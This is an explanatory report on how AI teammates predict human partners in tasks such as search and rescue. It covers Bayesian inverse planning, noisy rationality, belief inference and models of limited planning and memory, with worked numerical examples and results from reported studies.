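# Theory of mind and bounded rationality in human-AI teams: how AI agents predict human teammates, and how simple the models can be

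## What an AI teammate must predict, and where limits enter

In a human-AI team, people and AI agents (programs or robots that choose their own actions) work on the same task and depend on what the others do. To choose well, an AI agent has to predict what its human teammates will do next. Research on this problem draws on two older ideas. Theory of mind, from psychology, explains people's actions by what they want and believe. Bounded rationality, from economics, explains them by how much people can work out, remember and attend to before they have to act. Most predictions need some of both, and it is easy to mistake a limit on someone's thinking for an odd goal or a false belief.

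### A left turn in a damaged building

A rescuer and an AI agent are searching a damaged office building. The rescuer can treat casualties. The agent controls a small robot that can clear rubble and talk to her by radio, but cannot treat anyone. There are two casualties. One, in the right wing behind rubble, is bleeding heavily and will die unless treated within the next few minutes. The other, in the left wing, has a broken arm and can wait. The rescuer comes to the junction between the wings and turns left.

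The robot's best move depends on why she did that. Here are five possible reasons, all of them ordinary.

| Why she turned left | What the robot should do | What would waste time |
|---|---|---|
| She has decided to treat the broken arm first | Clear the rubble on the right, so that she can get through straight afterwards | Telling her where the urgent casualty is, which she knows |
| She believes that the urgent casualty is on the left | Tell her the right location | Clearing a path on the left |
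| She is heading for the urgent casualty by a way round that looks quicker, and has not thought far enough ahead to realise that it ends at a locked stairwell | Warn her about the stairwell | Repeating the location |
| She heard the location over the radio and has since forgotten it | Repeat it in a few words | A long explanation |
| She is fetching a dressing from the left wing and expects the robot to clear the way on the right | Go right at once | Following her, or asking what she is doing |

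All five reasons lead to the same first steps down the left corridor, so the AI agent cannot tell from those steps which reason is the true one.

The scene is a simplified version of tasks that researchers already use. *Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior* (2022) describes a search-and-rescue test bed in the video game Minecraft. A programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed it to build AI teammates that infer mental states and predict what people will need. In the version described in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021), three players have fifteen minutes to search a collapsed office building. Treating a critically injured victim earns the team more points than treating a regular one, but all three players must be present. Players can leave numbered markers at doors, but one player has a legend that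 swaps the markers for "no victim here" and "regular victims here". Nobody has told the players that their legends might differ, so that player may walk past a room with a casualty in it and teammates would have no reason to suspect why.

### Goals, beliefs, intentions, plans

A *goal* is a state of affairs someone tries to bring about, such as a bandaged casualty. A *belief* is whatever someone takes to be true, correctly or not. An *intention* involves commitment as well as desire. The rescuer wants both casualties treated, but at any moment she has committed to treating one. A *plan* arranges intentions as steps towards a goal, usually with gaps to fill in later. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of such partial plans, and most AI work uses the word in roughly this sense.

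A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the person might meet, including those her plan does not cover. A *shared team reward* is one score for the whole team, such as ten points for the urgent casualty and two for the broken arm, whoever does the work. In principle, a shared reward removes conflicts of interest, but it does not make teammates believe the same things or settle on the same plan. This is why the left turn is a puzzle even though the rescuer and the robot share a reward.

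Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argue in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that agents need plans because thinking takes time and the world changes meanwhile. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best action afresh at every moment. Humans and robots cannot, so they commit to a plan and use it to narrow the options they consider. In the proposed architecture, a filter discards options that clash with the current plan, and a separate override lets the agent reconsider the plan when certain events occur. The override must be sensitive enough that the agent does not keep following a plan after the facts have changed, but not so sensitive that the plan no longer saves thought.

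The rescuer who turned left may have decided at the entrance to sweep the left wing first, before anyone knew about the bleeding casualty, and may not have weighed left against right at the junction at all. Her intention is partly a product of her limited capacity to think, so an AI teammate can't fully separate what she wants from how much she can think.

The *human model* is whatever the AI agent uses to predict the rescuer's actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes in part of the observed history and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be about her next action, written P(a | H), the probability of action a after history H, or about a goal, a belief, a plan or a general type of behaviour. This definition is broad enough to include both a tally of how often she turns left and a detailed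 simulation of her reasoning. The AI agent can use the predictions in its own planning, or to pick a ready-made strategy that suits the type of person it seems to be working with.

### Theory of mind and bounded rationality

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about chimpanzees. They wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. They also distinguished a thinner form, which attributes only a purpose to the other individual, from a fuller one, which adds what the other knows or believes. A robot with the thinner form could work out that the rescuer is trying to reach a casualty, but it could not represent that she has the wrong room in mind. In engineering the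 term has shifted a little. Soares and colleagues say that their agent simply assumes that people have distinct mental states and tries to infer them. In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) say that an AI helper needs to be able to infer beliefs from observations, predict behaviour from those beliefs, and handle beliefs about beliefs.

The perfectly rational chooser of economic theory knows all the options, foresees their consequences and can work out which is best. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing this figure with one whose choices fit the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. This idea became known as bounded rationality, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to 1957. Simon observed that some of the constraints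 on a choice lie "within the skin" of the chooser. A person may consider only some of the options open to her, and may take the first outcome that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In chess, for example, Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but that a player who looks only for a clearly winning position could get by with examining fewer than a hundred. In this report bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, memory, attention and computation allow. This definition is slightly more optimistic than Simon's, since he allowed that people's shortcuts may not be the best ones even for a mind of their capacity.

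An AI agent needs both ideas to predict a teammate. Even if it knew that the rescuer wants to reach the urgent casualty and correctly believes the casualty is in the right wing, it could not predict her next step without some assumption about how she gets from wants and beliefs to actions. If it assumes perfect planning, it will predict a right turn. If it assumes that she looks only a few metres ahead, it may well predict a left turn, because the left corridor is clear and the right one starts with rubble. The agent also needs such an assumption for inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs from actions by working out which of them would have led a planner to act that way.

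### Where the limits enter

The most obvious limits are on the rescuer's planning, memory and attention. The locked stairwell illustrates a planning limit, and the forgotten radio message a memory limit. She may instead have missed the message because she was listening for voices behind a wall, which would be a limit of attention. A *limited-capacity model* represents these limits explicitly, for instance as the number of steps she looks ahead. An AI whose model of her leaves them out can attribute the resulting errors only to her goals or beliefs. When she turns left, it will tend to infer that she does not care much about the bleeding casualty, or thinks the casualty is somewhere else.

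Limits also affect how the rescuer reasons about the AI agent. If she turns left because she expects the robot to go right, she is acting on a prediction of her own. She might also consider what the robot expects of her, and so on, but people do not take this reasoning very far. Premack and Woodruff suggest that people become uncomfortable at about four embedded steps, and Gurney and colleagues, summarising work on strategic games, report that people generally do not go much beyond two. How many levels a team needs is a separate question. The rescuer may also misunderstand the robot in ways she would not misunderstand a human colleague. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) argues that a mixed team needs a human model of the machine as well as a machine model of the human, and that neither reduces to the theory of mind people use on each other. For example, she may overestimate what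 the robot's camera can detect through dust and rely on help the robot cannot give.

The AI agent's own capacity to model her is also limited. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, point out that artificial systems have limited computation, just as people do. Exact inference about someone's mind has to compare every combination of the mental states under consideration. With three possible goals and four possible beliefs, the robot has twelve explanations of the left turn to compare. Adding five possible planning depths raises the total to sixty. Albrecht and Stone describe the same problem in methods that infer plans from complex hierarchies of actions, where the number of candidate plans often grows exponentially.

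Designers respond by simplifying the agent's models of others. In PsychSim, a simulation platform that Gurney and colleagues describe, these models are usually more abstract than the one the agent uses for its own decisions. Designers leave out variables that have little effect on the agent's own results, and make the simulated person's choices somewhat random to account for the resulting uncertainty.

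That randomness comes from limits on the computer's processing and is not evidence about the person. I think this distinction is the easiest one to overlook, because "a simple model of a human" can mean two things. It can mean a model of someone who plans only a few steps ahead, which may take a lot of computation if the AI agent has to work out how many steps. It can also mean a model that takes little computation to run, which may portray the person as a perfect planner. If a model of this second kind predicts well, that doesn't prove that people think simply.

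### What "adequate" could mean

Whether a limited-capacity model is adequate depends on its purpose. The literature uses at least three standards: whether the model predicts the person's next action, whether it recovers their true intention, and whether the team does better with it than without it. *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task* (2020) distinguishes the first two by treating a rescuer's next location and strategy for choosing between casualties as separate things to predict.

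Predicting actions is the easiest standard to check, since the next action soon follows. Pöppel and Kopp deliberately use it as a stand-in for the other standards because, at least in the mazes they study, different mental states lead to very different actions, so a model could hardly predict well with the mental state wrong. At the junction, however, five different mental states produce the same walk down the same corridor. A model that had learned only that this rescuer tends to go left would predict every step of it, but would not help the robot decide what to say to her. Her behaviour will eventually rule out some of the explanations, for instance when she reaches the locked stairwell and either looks surprised or picks up the dressing next to it, but by then the bleeding casualty may have only a minute left.

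A model can also fail in the opposite way, by correctly identifying that she means to save the urgent casualty but wrongly predicting a right turn because it overestimates her foresight.

The team's result doesn't always match how well the AI agent reads a teammate's intention or predicts her actions. Suppose the agent concludes that the rescuer has chosen to treat the broken arm first, when she is actually fetching a dressing and counting on the robot to clear the way. The correct response is the same in both cases, so the robot goes right and clears the rubble, and the team gets its ten points. Now suppose instead that the model predicts her path perfectly, but the robot uses the prediction only to keep out of her way, and the casualty dies.

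How accurate a model has to be therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does, as Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) argue in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*. Acting on a wrong inference can leave a team worse off than making no inference. If acting on a correct reading of the rescuer gains the team one point compared with doing nothing, and acting on a wrong one loses one point, the AI agent needs to be right more than half the time. If a wrong reading loses three points, say because the robot calls her back from the corridor where she was about to find the dressing, the agent needs to be right more than three times in four. A human model that is accurate enough to use in one building may therefore do more harm than good in another.

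## Inferring goals and beliefs by reversing a model of planning

An AI agent that weighs the harm of a wrong guess needs a probability for each explanation of what its teammate is doing. The standard method, Bayesian theory of mind, models how a person with a given goal and belief would act, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal and belief is given the person's actions. It is a form of inverse planning.

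### Planning forwards, inferring backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares goal inference to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns a goal into actions, and an observer has to recover the goal from the actions.

The forward half is a *generative model*. It consists of a description of the environment, a list of possible goals, and a planner that gives the probability of each action for each goal. In the 2009 study the environment is a maze, and every step costs something until the agent reaches its goal, so a good planner takes the shortest route. The backward half is Bayes' rule:

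P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of each goal before the person acts. The term before it is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as this person did. Multiplying the two for each goal and scaling the results to sum to one gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal given the actions. To predict the next action, the observer uses the planner to predict what someone with each goal would do next and weights these predictions by the posterior.

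The planner uses the layout to work out what to expect, so the method can handle a new building without a large set of recorded actions. It also takes into account routes that the person could have taken but didn't. In some of Baker and colleagues' mazes, an agent walked round a wall towards two goals, A and B. People watching rated the goals about equally likely when the wall was solid, but the same walk made them think B less likely when the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model's probabilities shifted in the same way.

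### Noisy rationality

A planner that always took the best action would give every other action a probability of zero, and a single slip by the rescuer would rule out her true goal for good. Inverse planning therefore usually assumes noisy rationality, also known as the Boltzmann model:

P(a | goal, belief) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, which in a maze is minus the number of steps the route will take if it starts with a. The sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β is the person's assumed reliability. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action.

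Suppose that the rescuer wants to reach either the left casualty or the right one, that the AI agent starts with equal priors, and that a wrong turn adds two steps to the route. With β = 1, the probability that the rescuer turns left is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 88%, if the goal is the left casualty and 12% if it is the right one. One left turn therefore makes the left goal 88% likely. Each further left turn at a similar junction multiplies the odds of the left goal by e^(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and only 1.6 when β is 0.25.

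| | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Left goal after one left turn | 88% | 62% |
| Left goal after three left turns | 99.8% | 82% |
| Left turns needed to pass 95% | 2 | 6 |

The rescuer's actions are the same in both columns, so only the assumed reliability, β, affects how fast the AI agent becomes sure. This can change what the agent does. If it must be more than 75% sure before acting, it should act after one turn when β is 1 but wait for the third turn when β is 0.25.

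The best-fitting value of β depends on what the rest of the model leaves out, as well as on how reliable people are. In the first of the 2009 experiments, sixteen people watched 99 animations of agents in mazes and rated the possible goals. Baker and colleagues fitted several models to the ratings. A model in which the agent keeps one goal throughout matched the ratings best with β at 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise. A model in which the agent may change its goal on the way needed less noise, and its best β was 2.0. At the junction, a single left turn would give 73% confidence in the left goal with β at 0.5, and 98% with β at 2.0.

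The formula also assumes that people make mistakes only in the final choice. The values come from a planner that always finds the shortest route, and the simulated person sometimes fails to take it. A rescuer who looks only three steps ahead makes a different kind of mistake, and representing it requires an explicit limit on planning. Her mistakes are also likely to be related. If she has misread the floor plan, that one error may make her turn the wrong way at three junctions, and an AI agent that treats the turns as three independent pieces of evidence will become too confident.

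### Adding beliefs

The 2009 model assumes that the person sees the whole environment, so it can't represent a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) inferred beliefs and desires together. The fullest version is in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). In its generative model, the person sees what is in her line of sight, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then chooses an action by noisy planning from those beliefs. The observer inverts this model to infer from her actions what she saw, believed and wanted.

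In the study's main example, a student leaves the office to find lunch. The student walks past a Korean food truck in the near parking space, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck in the far space, and turns back to the Korean one. Both the model and people who watched this concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a method that considered only visible objects as possible goals could not have inferred this one.

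At the junction, suppose the AI agent gives a 90% chance that the rescuer knows where both casualties are and a 10% chance that she has them the wrong way round. The urgent casualty is really on the right and the broken arm on the left. Both goals start at 50%, and β is 1. After she turns left, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| What she wants | Where she thinks the casualties are | Probability |
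|---|---|---|
| The broken arm | Correct | 79% |
| The urgent casualty | Correct (the turn was a slip) | 11% |
| The urgent casualty | The wrong way round | 9% |
| The broken arm | The wrong way round (the turn was a slip) | 1% |

The total for the broken arm is 80%, compared with 88% in a model that doesn't allow for false beliefs. The AI agent is less sure because it considers more possible states of mind.

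There is good evidence that people reason in roughly this way. In 73 food-truck scenarios, the model's inferences correlated with sixteen people's average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that could represent only true beliefs correlated at 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Simple cues sometimes did surprisingly well. A formula that used only the direction of movement matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did worse on desires (0.62). In the 2009 mazes, the rule "the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards" correlated with the ratings at 0.96, against 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. The rule and the model differed mainly in a small set of trials where the last step was ambiguous and the earlier path was not.

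However, these experiments compare the model's judgements with those of human observers, while an AI teammate has to judge the person it is observing correctly. The agents were animations, so they had no real goals or beliefs against which to check the judgements. The researchers fitted β to the observers' ratings, so it measures how reliable people thought the agents were. They also excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because the agent's behaviour did not fit any rational explanation, but a theory of bounded rationality has to account for such behaviour. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people over-attribute rationality to one another. If so, a machine that copied human judgements perfectly would make the same mistake.

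### What the full calculation costs

Bayes' rule requires a score for every combination of goal and belief, because each combination's probability depends on the total of all the scores. A dozen combinations are easy to score, but the number doubles with each door that the rescuer may believe to be open or blocked. With ten doors in the building, she could have any of 1,024 sets of beliefs, and with three possible goals that makes 3,072 combinations.

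Each combination of beliefs and desires also needs its own plan, and planning is harder for someone who is unsure of the facts, since the best plan may include going to look. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle some very large problems. Their program updates all the combinations at once, which they say could become unworkable in richer settings. They suggest that an observer might instead alternate, using the current guess about a person's desires to update the guess about her beliefs, and then the reverse.

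Recent work keeps this structure and tries to reduce computation in other ways. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the same noisy-rationality formula and the same joint posterior over goals and beliefs. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) computes that posterior with particle filters, which track a limited sample of possible explanations and reweight them after each new action. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model supplies plausible actions for each goal, which avoids computing an optimal policy for every goal. All three methods still require someone to list the right kinds of goals and beliefs in advance.

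### Switching between simple observers

Pöppel and Kopp ran an early test of cheaper observers on what people actually did, instead of on ratings of animations. They recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through six small mazes, each with four possible exits of different colours, and collected 687 complete walks. Each maze appeared in one of three conditions:

- *No uncertainty*: the person saw the whole maze and a single exit.
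- *Destination uncertainty*: the person saw the whole maze and all four exits, but an exit showed its colour only once it was in the figure's line of sight. The instruction was to find, say, the red one.
- *Path uncertainty*: the person saw the exit but only the part of the maze within three squares of the figure.

With no uncertainty, over 83% of walks were at most a fifth longer than the shortest possible route. This fell to about 32% with path uncertainty and under 8% with destination uncertainty, because people had to go from exit to exit looking for the right colour. People who could not see the maze tended to head straight for the exit, which in one maze led nearly all of them into the same dead end.

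The full model considers four goals, 24 ways of arranging the colours among the exits, and two possibilities for what the person knows about the walls, which makes 192 combinations. A grid of 13 by 20 squares allows about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸ arrangements of walls, far too many to list, so Pöppel and Kopp simplified drastically by assuming that people either know the walls or treat every square they haven't seen as open.

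They also built three specialised models, each of which assumes something about what the person knows. The simplest assumes the person knows both the maze and the exits, which leaves only four goals to compare. Another assumes the person knows the maze but not which exit is which (96 combinations). The last assumes the person knows where the exit is and treats unseen squares as open (four combinations). All three use the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1.5. They take little compute, but they still treat the person as a planner who usually finds the best route given those beliefs.

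The switching observer uses one specialised model at a time:

1. It starts with the simplest model, which in effect credits the person with everything the observer knows.
2. After each step it adds up its *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person took. An action it thought 50% likely adds 0.7, and one it thought 5% likely adds 3.0.
3. As long as the total stays at or below 20, it keeps the same model. Twenty is about what 29 steps would add if it had given each of them a 50% chance.
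4. When the total passes 20, it runs all the specialised models over the whole walk so far and adopts the one that explains it best, which may be the one it already has.
5. It then raises the threshold by half, to 30 and later to 45, so that it doesn't keep stopping to check.

The score for each model is the same quantity, the total negative log-likelihood of a walk, averaged over walks. Lower is better.

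| Condition | Full model | Specialised model for that condition | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 29.1 | 13.8 | 13.1 |
| Destination uncertainty | 48.9 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Path uncertainty | 53.1 | 42.3 | 40.9 |
| All walks | 43.7 | – | 34.2 |

With no uncertainty, people took about 48 steps on average. Given the scores in the first row, the full model therefore typically gave the person's next step a probability of about 55%, and the specialised model about 75%.

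Scores varied widely between walks, partly because surprise adds up over a longer walk. The standard deviation over all walks was 46.3 for switching and 42.0 for the full model, about as large as the averages. Comparing the models walk by walk avoids this problem, and switching did at least as well as the full model on 85% of walks. Its advantage still depends heavily on the condition. With destination uncertainty, the two averages were practically equal. The simplest model did badly in that condition, scoring 75.4, because it wrongly assumes that people know which exit is which.

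Pöppel and Kopp attribute the overall result to the full model being too flexible. It can't rule out most of its combinations until the person has seen some exits, and until then it assigns about the same probability to almost any action. A specialised model allows far fewer possibilities, so it makes stronger predictions, which are good as long as its assumption holds.

This is correct, but the full model probably looks worse than it had to because it keeps separate probabilities for goals and beliefs. In the junction example, the AI agent might start with no idea which casualty the rescuer wants or where she thinks each one is, and then see her turn left. Whichever casualty she wants, she probably thinks it is on the left, so a calculation that keeps goals and beliefs together gives a 79% chance that she will turn left again at the next similar junction (with β = 1). If the agent keeps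 one set of probabilities for goals and another for beliefs, the left turn changes neither set, and the prediction stays at 50%. This is because she could have turned left for either casualty, if she believed that casualty was on the left.

The full model in *Satisficing Mentalizing* works in the second way. It multiplies separate probabilities for the goal, the arrangement of exits and the knowledge of the walls, and it updates the arrangement only from what the person could see. Someone could walk thirty steps towards one exit without the model inferring that they are heading there. Baker and colleagues' program instead assigns probabilities to combinations. Some of the gap between 43.7 and 34.2 may therefore come from the full model's simplification rather than its generality.

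The switching score has the opposite problem. It includes predictions that switching made only in hindsight, too late for a robot to act on. Pöppel and Kopp report that switching ends with exactly the same total as whichever specialised model it finishes on. That can only happen if, after a switch, the new model's score for the earlier steps replaces the score of the model used at the time. In the destination-uncertainty condition, at least 83% of the walks ended in such a tie with that condition's specialised model, although switching always starts with a different one.

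This problem doesn't affect the scores of the specialised models. They show that a very simple model of a person can predict real behaviour well when it makes the right assumption about what the person knows. It is less clear how quickly an observer can find the right assumption while the person is still walking.

Switching took 2.6 milliseconds on average, against 33.2 for the full model. The number of combinations explains only part of the difference, since the specialised model with 96 combinations, half as many as the full model, took 1.5 milliseconds. Much of the rest seems to come from measuring distances. In a known maze the program can store and reuse distances, but when it treats unseen squares as open, the distances can change every time the person sees a new part of the maze. Even 33 milliseconds is a small delay for a robot. The saving would start to matter in a building with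 many more rooms, doors and possible beliefs, but the designer would then also need many more specialised models, and the switching rule checks all of them each time it reconsiders the current one.

### An observer who stops early

Pöppel and Kopp limit how many explanations an AI system considers at once. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) proposes a similar limit in how people infer others' mental states. The observer considers one explanation at a time instead of keeping a probability for every explanation. They score how well it fits the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 and add the score to a running level of confidence. If confidence passes an upper threshold, the observer stops and accepts the best explanation so far. Otherwise they try another, up to a fixed number. If they reach that number, they accept the best explanation provisionally if confidence is middling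 and reject it if confidence is low.

The fixed number is the observer's *sophistication*, which is 3 in the worked example. It also limits how deeply the observer can nest one person's thoughts inside another's. When the observer reasons about somebody else, the depth is the smaller of the observer's own sophistication and the sophistication it attributes to that person. For example, an observer capable of three levels who thinks a teammate is capable of two will stop at two. The observer may stop sooner if another level would add too little confidence to be worth the effort.

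At the junction, such an observer might first think that the rescuer has decided to treat the broken arm. This explanation fits a left turn very well. If it scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.90, as in Gurney and Marsella's simulation, the observer stops searching and never considers the locked stairwell, the forgotten message or the dressing.

Confidence can also build up from explanations that contradict each other. In the simulation, confidence after several attempts is one minus the product of the misfits, so three rival explanations that each score 0.6 bring it to 0.60, then 0.84, then 0.94. Gurney and Marsella say that a high value means only that the behaviour makes sense, not that the chosen explanation is correct. People may well think this way, but a robot that has to decide whether to call the rescuer back would do better with the probabilities of the rival explanations.

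The theory is more useful for explaining where beliefs come from. It derives them from a record of what a person has come across, in what order and from whom. In its main example, Sam reads "chocolate" on a bag that contains popcorn. If a trusted friend has already told Sam to ignore the label, Sam will believe the friend. If Sam has never come across the bag, Sam has no belief about it, which is different from having a false one. Similarly, the rescuer may never have heard the radio message, or she may have heard the wrong location from someone she trusts, and the robot might word its message differently in the two cases. Gurney and Marsella say that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given. The food-truck model is a partial exception because it infers what the student believes from what the student can see, but it does not represent hearsay or trust in a source.

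A rejected explanation also leaves a *residue*, the theory's term for the observer's reduced trust in the sources and relationships that the explanation relied on. This trust can recover later, but never completely.

Nobody has yet tested the theory on people. Gurney and Marsella describe their simulation as a "consistency witness", meaning it shows that the definitions can run together as one program. It recovers the right answer about the popcorn, but with numbers they chose for illustration. It barely tests the limit on depth, because at the default settings a separate rule that prunes branches leaves none at the second level. They say evidence against the theory would include finding that people always keep several explanations in play, each with its own probability, as the Bayesian account suggests, or that a failed attempt to read someone has no effect on the next attempt.

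## Models of limited planning, memory and attention

People often stop thinking before they find the best action. Noisy rationality cannot represent this because its formula bases an action's probability on how good the action is, not on how much work it takes to find that out.

Suppose turning right saves the rescuer two steps at each of two junctions. At one junction she can see the whole route down a straight corridor. At the other she has to work out from a floor plan that the corridor bends round behind the lifts. With β at 1, the formula gives her an 88% chance of turning right at each. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but heads for the blue star when finding the orange one takes more search. The best routes are the same length in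 both cases, so the noise model predicts no change. A lower β would make the blue star a more likely choice, but it would also predict more mistakes in easy mazes. Some designers let β vary with the situation, which helps if they can tell which situations are hard.

Other models simulate the limits on a person's planning, memory or attention. They stop her search for a plan early, estimate how much she searches, let her forget, or leave some objects out of her representation of the scene. The observer still reasons backwards from her actions, as in inverse planning, but the simulated person's mistakes now result from these limits.

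### Planning a few steps at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who never works out the whole route in advance. The designer supplies a list of possible goals, a description of what each action requires and changes, and a rough measure of distance to each goal, for example one that ignores locked doors. The simulated person then does the following:

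1. She draws a search budget at random. This is the number of situations she will consider before she moves, and with the main settings in the experiments it averages 38.
2. She searches outwards from where she is, usually but not always following up whichever situation looks most promising.
3. When the budget runs out, she adopts the route to the last situation she considered.
4. She follows this partial plan without further thought until it ends or something unexpected happens. Then she draws a new budget and plans again.

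Most of the randomness is in how the person plans. Once she has a plan she sticks to it, much as Bratman's agents do, so an observer can learn a lot about where she is going from a few steps.

The observer uses a particle filter in which each particle combines a goal with a partial plan. After each action, the observer plans further only for particles whose plans have run out. It occasionally brings back goals it had dropped, or tries a new plan from the point where a particle's prediction went wrong. This gives a probability for each goal after every step, without the observer having to plan across the whole building for every goal beforehand.

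The interrupted planner's advantage over the noise model is clearest when a plan fails. In a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, a figure tries to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people a figure that wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People recognise the goal as soon as the first door opens. The noise model then assigns the red gem a lower probability, because using up the key puts the gem out of reach, a very bad move for anyone who wants it. The interrupted planner allows for the possibility that the figure opened the first door without planning as far as the second.

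A robot that used the noise model could make the same error about the rescuer. As she committed to the route with the locked stairwell, when she most needed a warning, the robot would become more confident that she didn't want to reach the urgent casualty.

Alanqary and colleagues add two kinds of mistake to the model. A person may temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, and she may carry out a step wrongly. In a second game, a figure stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When it stacks "paer", both people and the extended model infer that it has misspelt "pear". The noise model rates "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves from there.

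In a pilot by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people judged the goals in ten puzzle runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with the interrupted planner and at 0.51 with the noise model. Alanqary and colleagues' extended model correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people in the gem puzzle and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in the block game. The noise model did slightly better on slips of action in the gem puzzle, the kind of mistake it was designed for. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block game, probably because the figure could undo them in a move or two. An explicit planning limit seems to matter most when a mistake is permanent or takes a long time to undo.

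The best-fitting noise level depended on the rest of the model in Baker and colleagues' mazes, and it also depends on the task. At the earlier junction, the rescuer would have a 56% chance of turning the right way with the value fitted to the gem puzzle, and a 98% chance with the value fitted to the block game.

Like the food-truck experiments, these experiments show how people interpret a figure's behaviour, not how people themselves behave. Observers could also infer a goal without knowing what had gone wrong. In the block game, 70% noticed a mistake, but they identified slips of action correctly only 20% of the time. A robot would need to do better, because a rescuer who has planned badly needs different help from one who has simply taken a wrong step.

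Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover the goals of real people. Five people solved the puzzles, thirty times each. Three quarters of the way through a run, the method's top guess was correct 79% of the time when the goal was one of three gems and 73% when it was one of five words. Both results are well above chance, but the test did not include the noise model for comparison, so it doesn't show that modelling the planning limit made the difference.

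The comparison on simulated behaviour does include the noise model, and there the interrupted planner's advantage is largely speed. In the gem puzzle, the noise model needed about 55 minutes of preparation and still failed to find usable plans, while the interrupted planner needed 3.3 seconds. The researchers also gave one version of the noise model the runs in advance, so that it could focus its planning on the right places. Three quarters of the way through a run, this version was more accurate than the interrupted planner in all four test domains (80% against 74% in the gem puzzle). After the first quarter, the interrupted planner was ahead in three of the four. An early answer would be useful to a robot, which could not see the run in advance.

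The method does worse when the person plans less than the method assumes. When simulated people had an average planning budget of 8 instead of 38, accuracy in the gem puzzle fell from 73% to 53%, partly because erratic behaviour is hard for any observer to interpret. The model also assumes that the person understands the environment correctly. If the rescuer has mixed up the casualties, the model can explain her turn only as short-sightedness or a different goal.

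### Estimating how much someone thinks

In the interrupted planner, the designer decides how large people's budgets tend to be. Jacob and colleagues estimate this from behaviour, for each person or group separately. They call the result a latent inference budget model, "latent" because nobody observes the budget directly:

P(a | s, i) = Σ_b P(b | i) × P(a | s, b)

Here s is the situation, i is the person or group, and b is the budget, the number of steps of reasoning before acting. The model predicts what someone would do with each budget and weights the predictions by how often this person or group uses that budget.

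Suppose the AI agent thinks it equally likely that the rescuer looks two steps ahead or ten. If she looks two steps ahead, the clear corridor on the left looks best, and she turns left 80% of the time. If she looks ten steps ahead, she realises that the route ends at a locked stairwell, and she turns left 10% of the time. The agent should then give a left turn a probability of 45%. If she turns left, the chance that she looked only two steps ahead rises from 50% to 89%, and the agent should probably warn her about the stairwell. The model draws a new planning depth for every decision, so the 89% applies to this turn. The agent's estimate of how far she usually looks ahead changes more slowly.

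Summing over budgets would normally require a separate search for each one. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop after any step and still give an answer. A twenty-step search includes all the shorter ones, so the program only has to record what the person would have done after each step. This takes 20 steps, compared with 210 for separate searches of one to twenty steps.

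To fit the model, a designer needs records of behaviour labelled by person or group, a search procedure that resembles human reasoning, and a goal that everyone in the data shares. The output is a spread of budgets for each group, together with the model's estimate of what people are trying to achieve if the designer hasn't supplied it. Jacob and colleagues tested the method in three settings. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

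| Test | What the budget counts | Alternative | Budget model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | Steps of lookahead | 20 | 44 |
| Colour game, grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the partner | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colour game, grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the partner | 83.5 | 82.7 |
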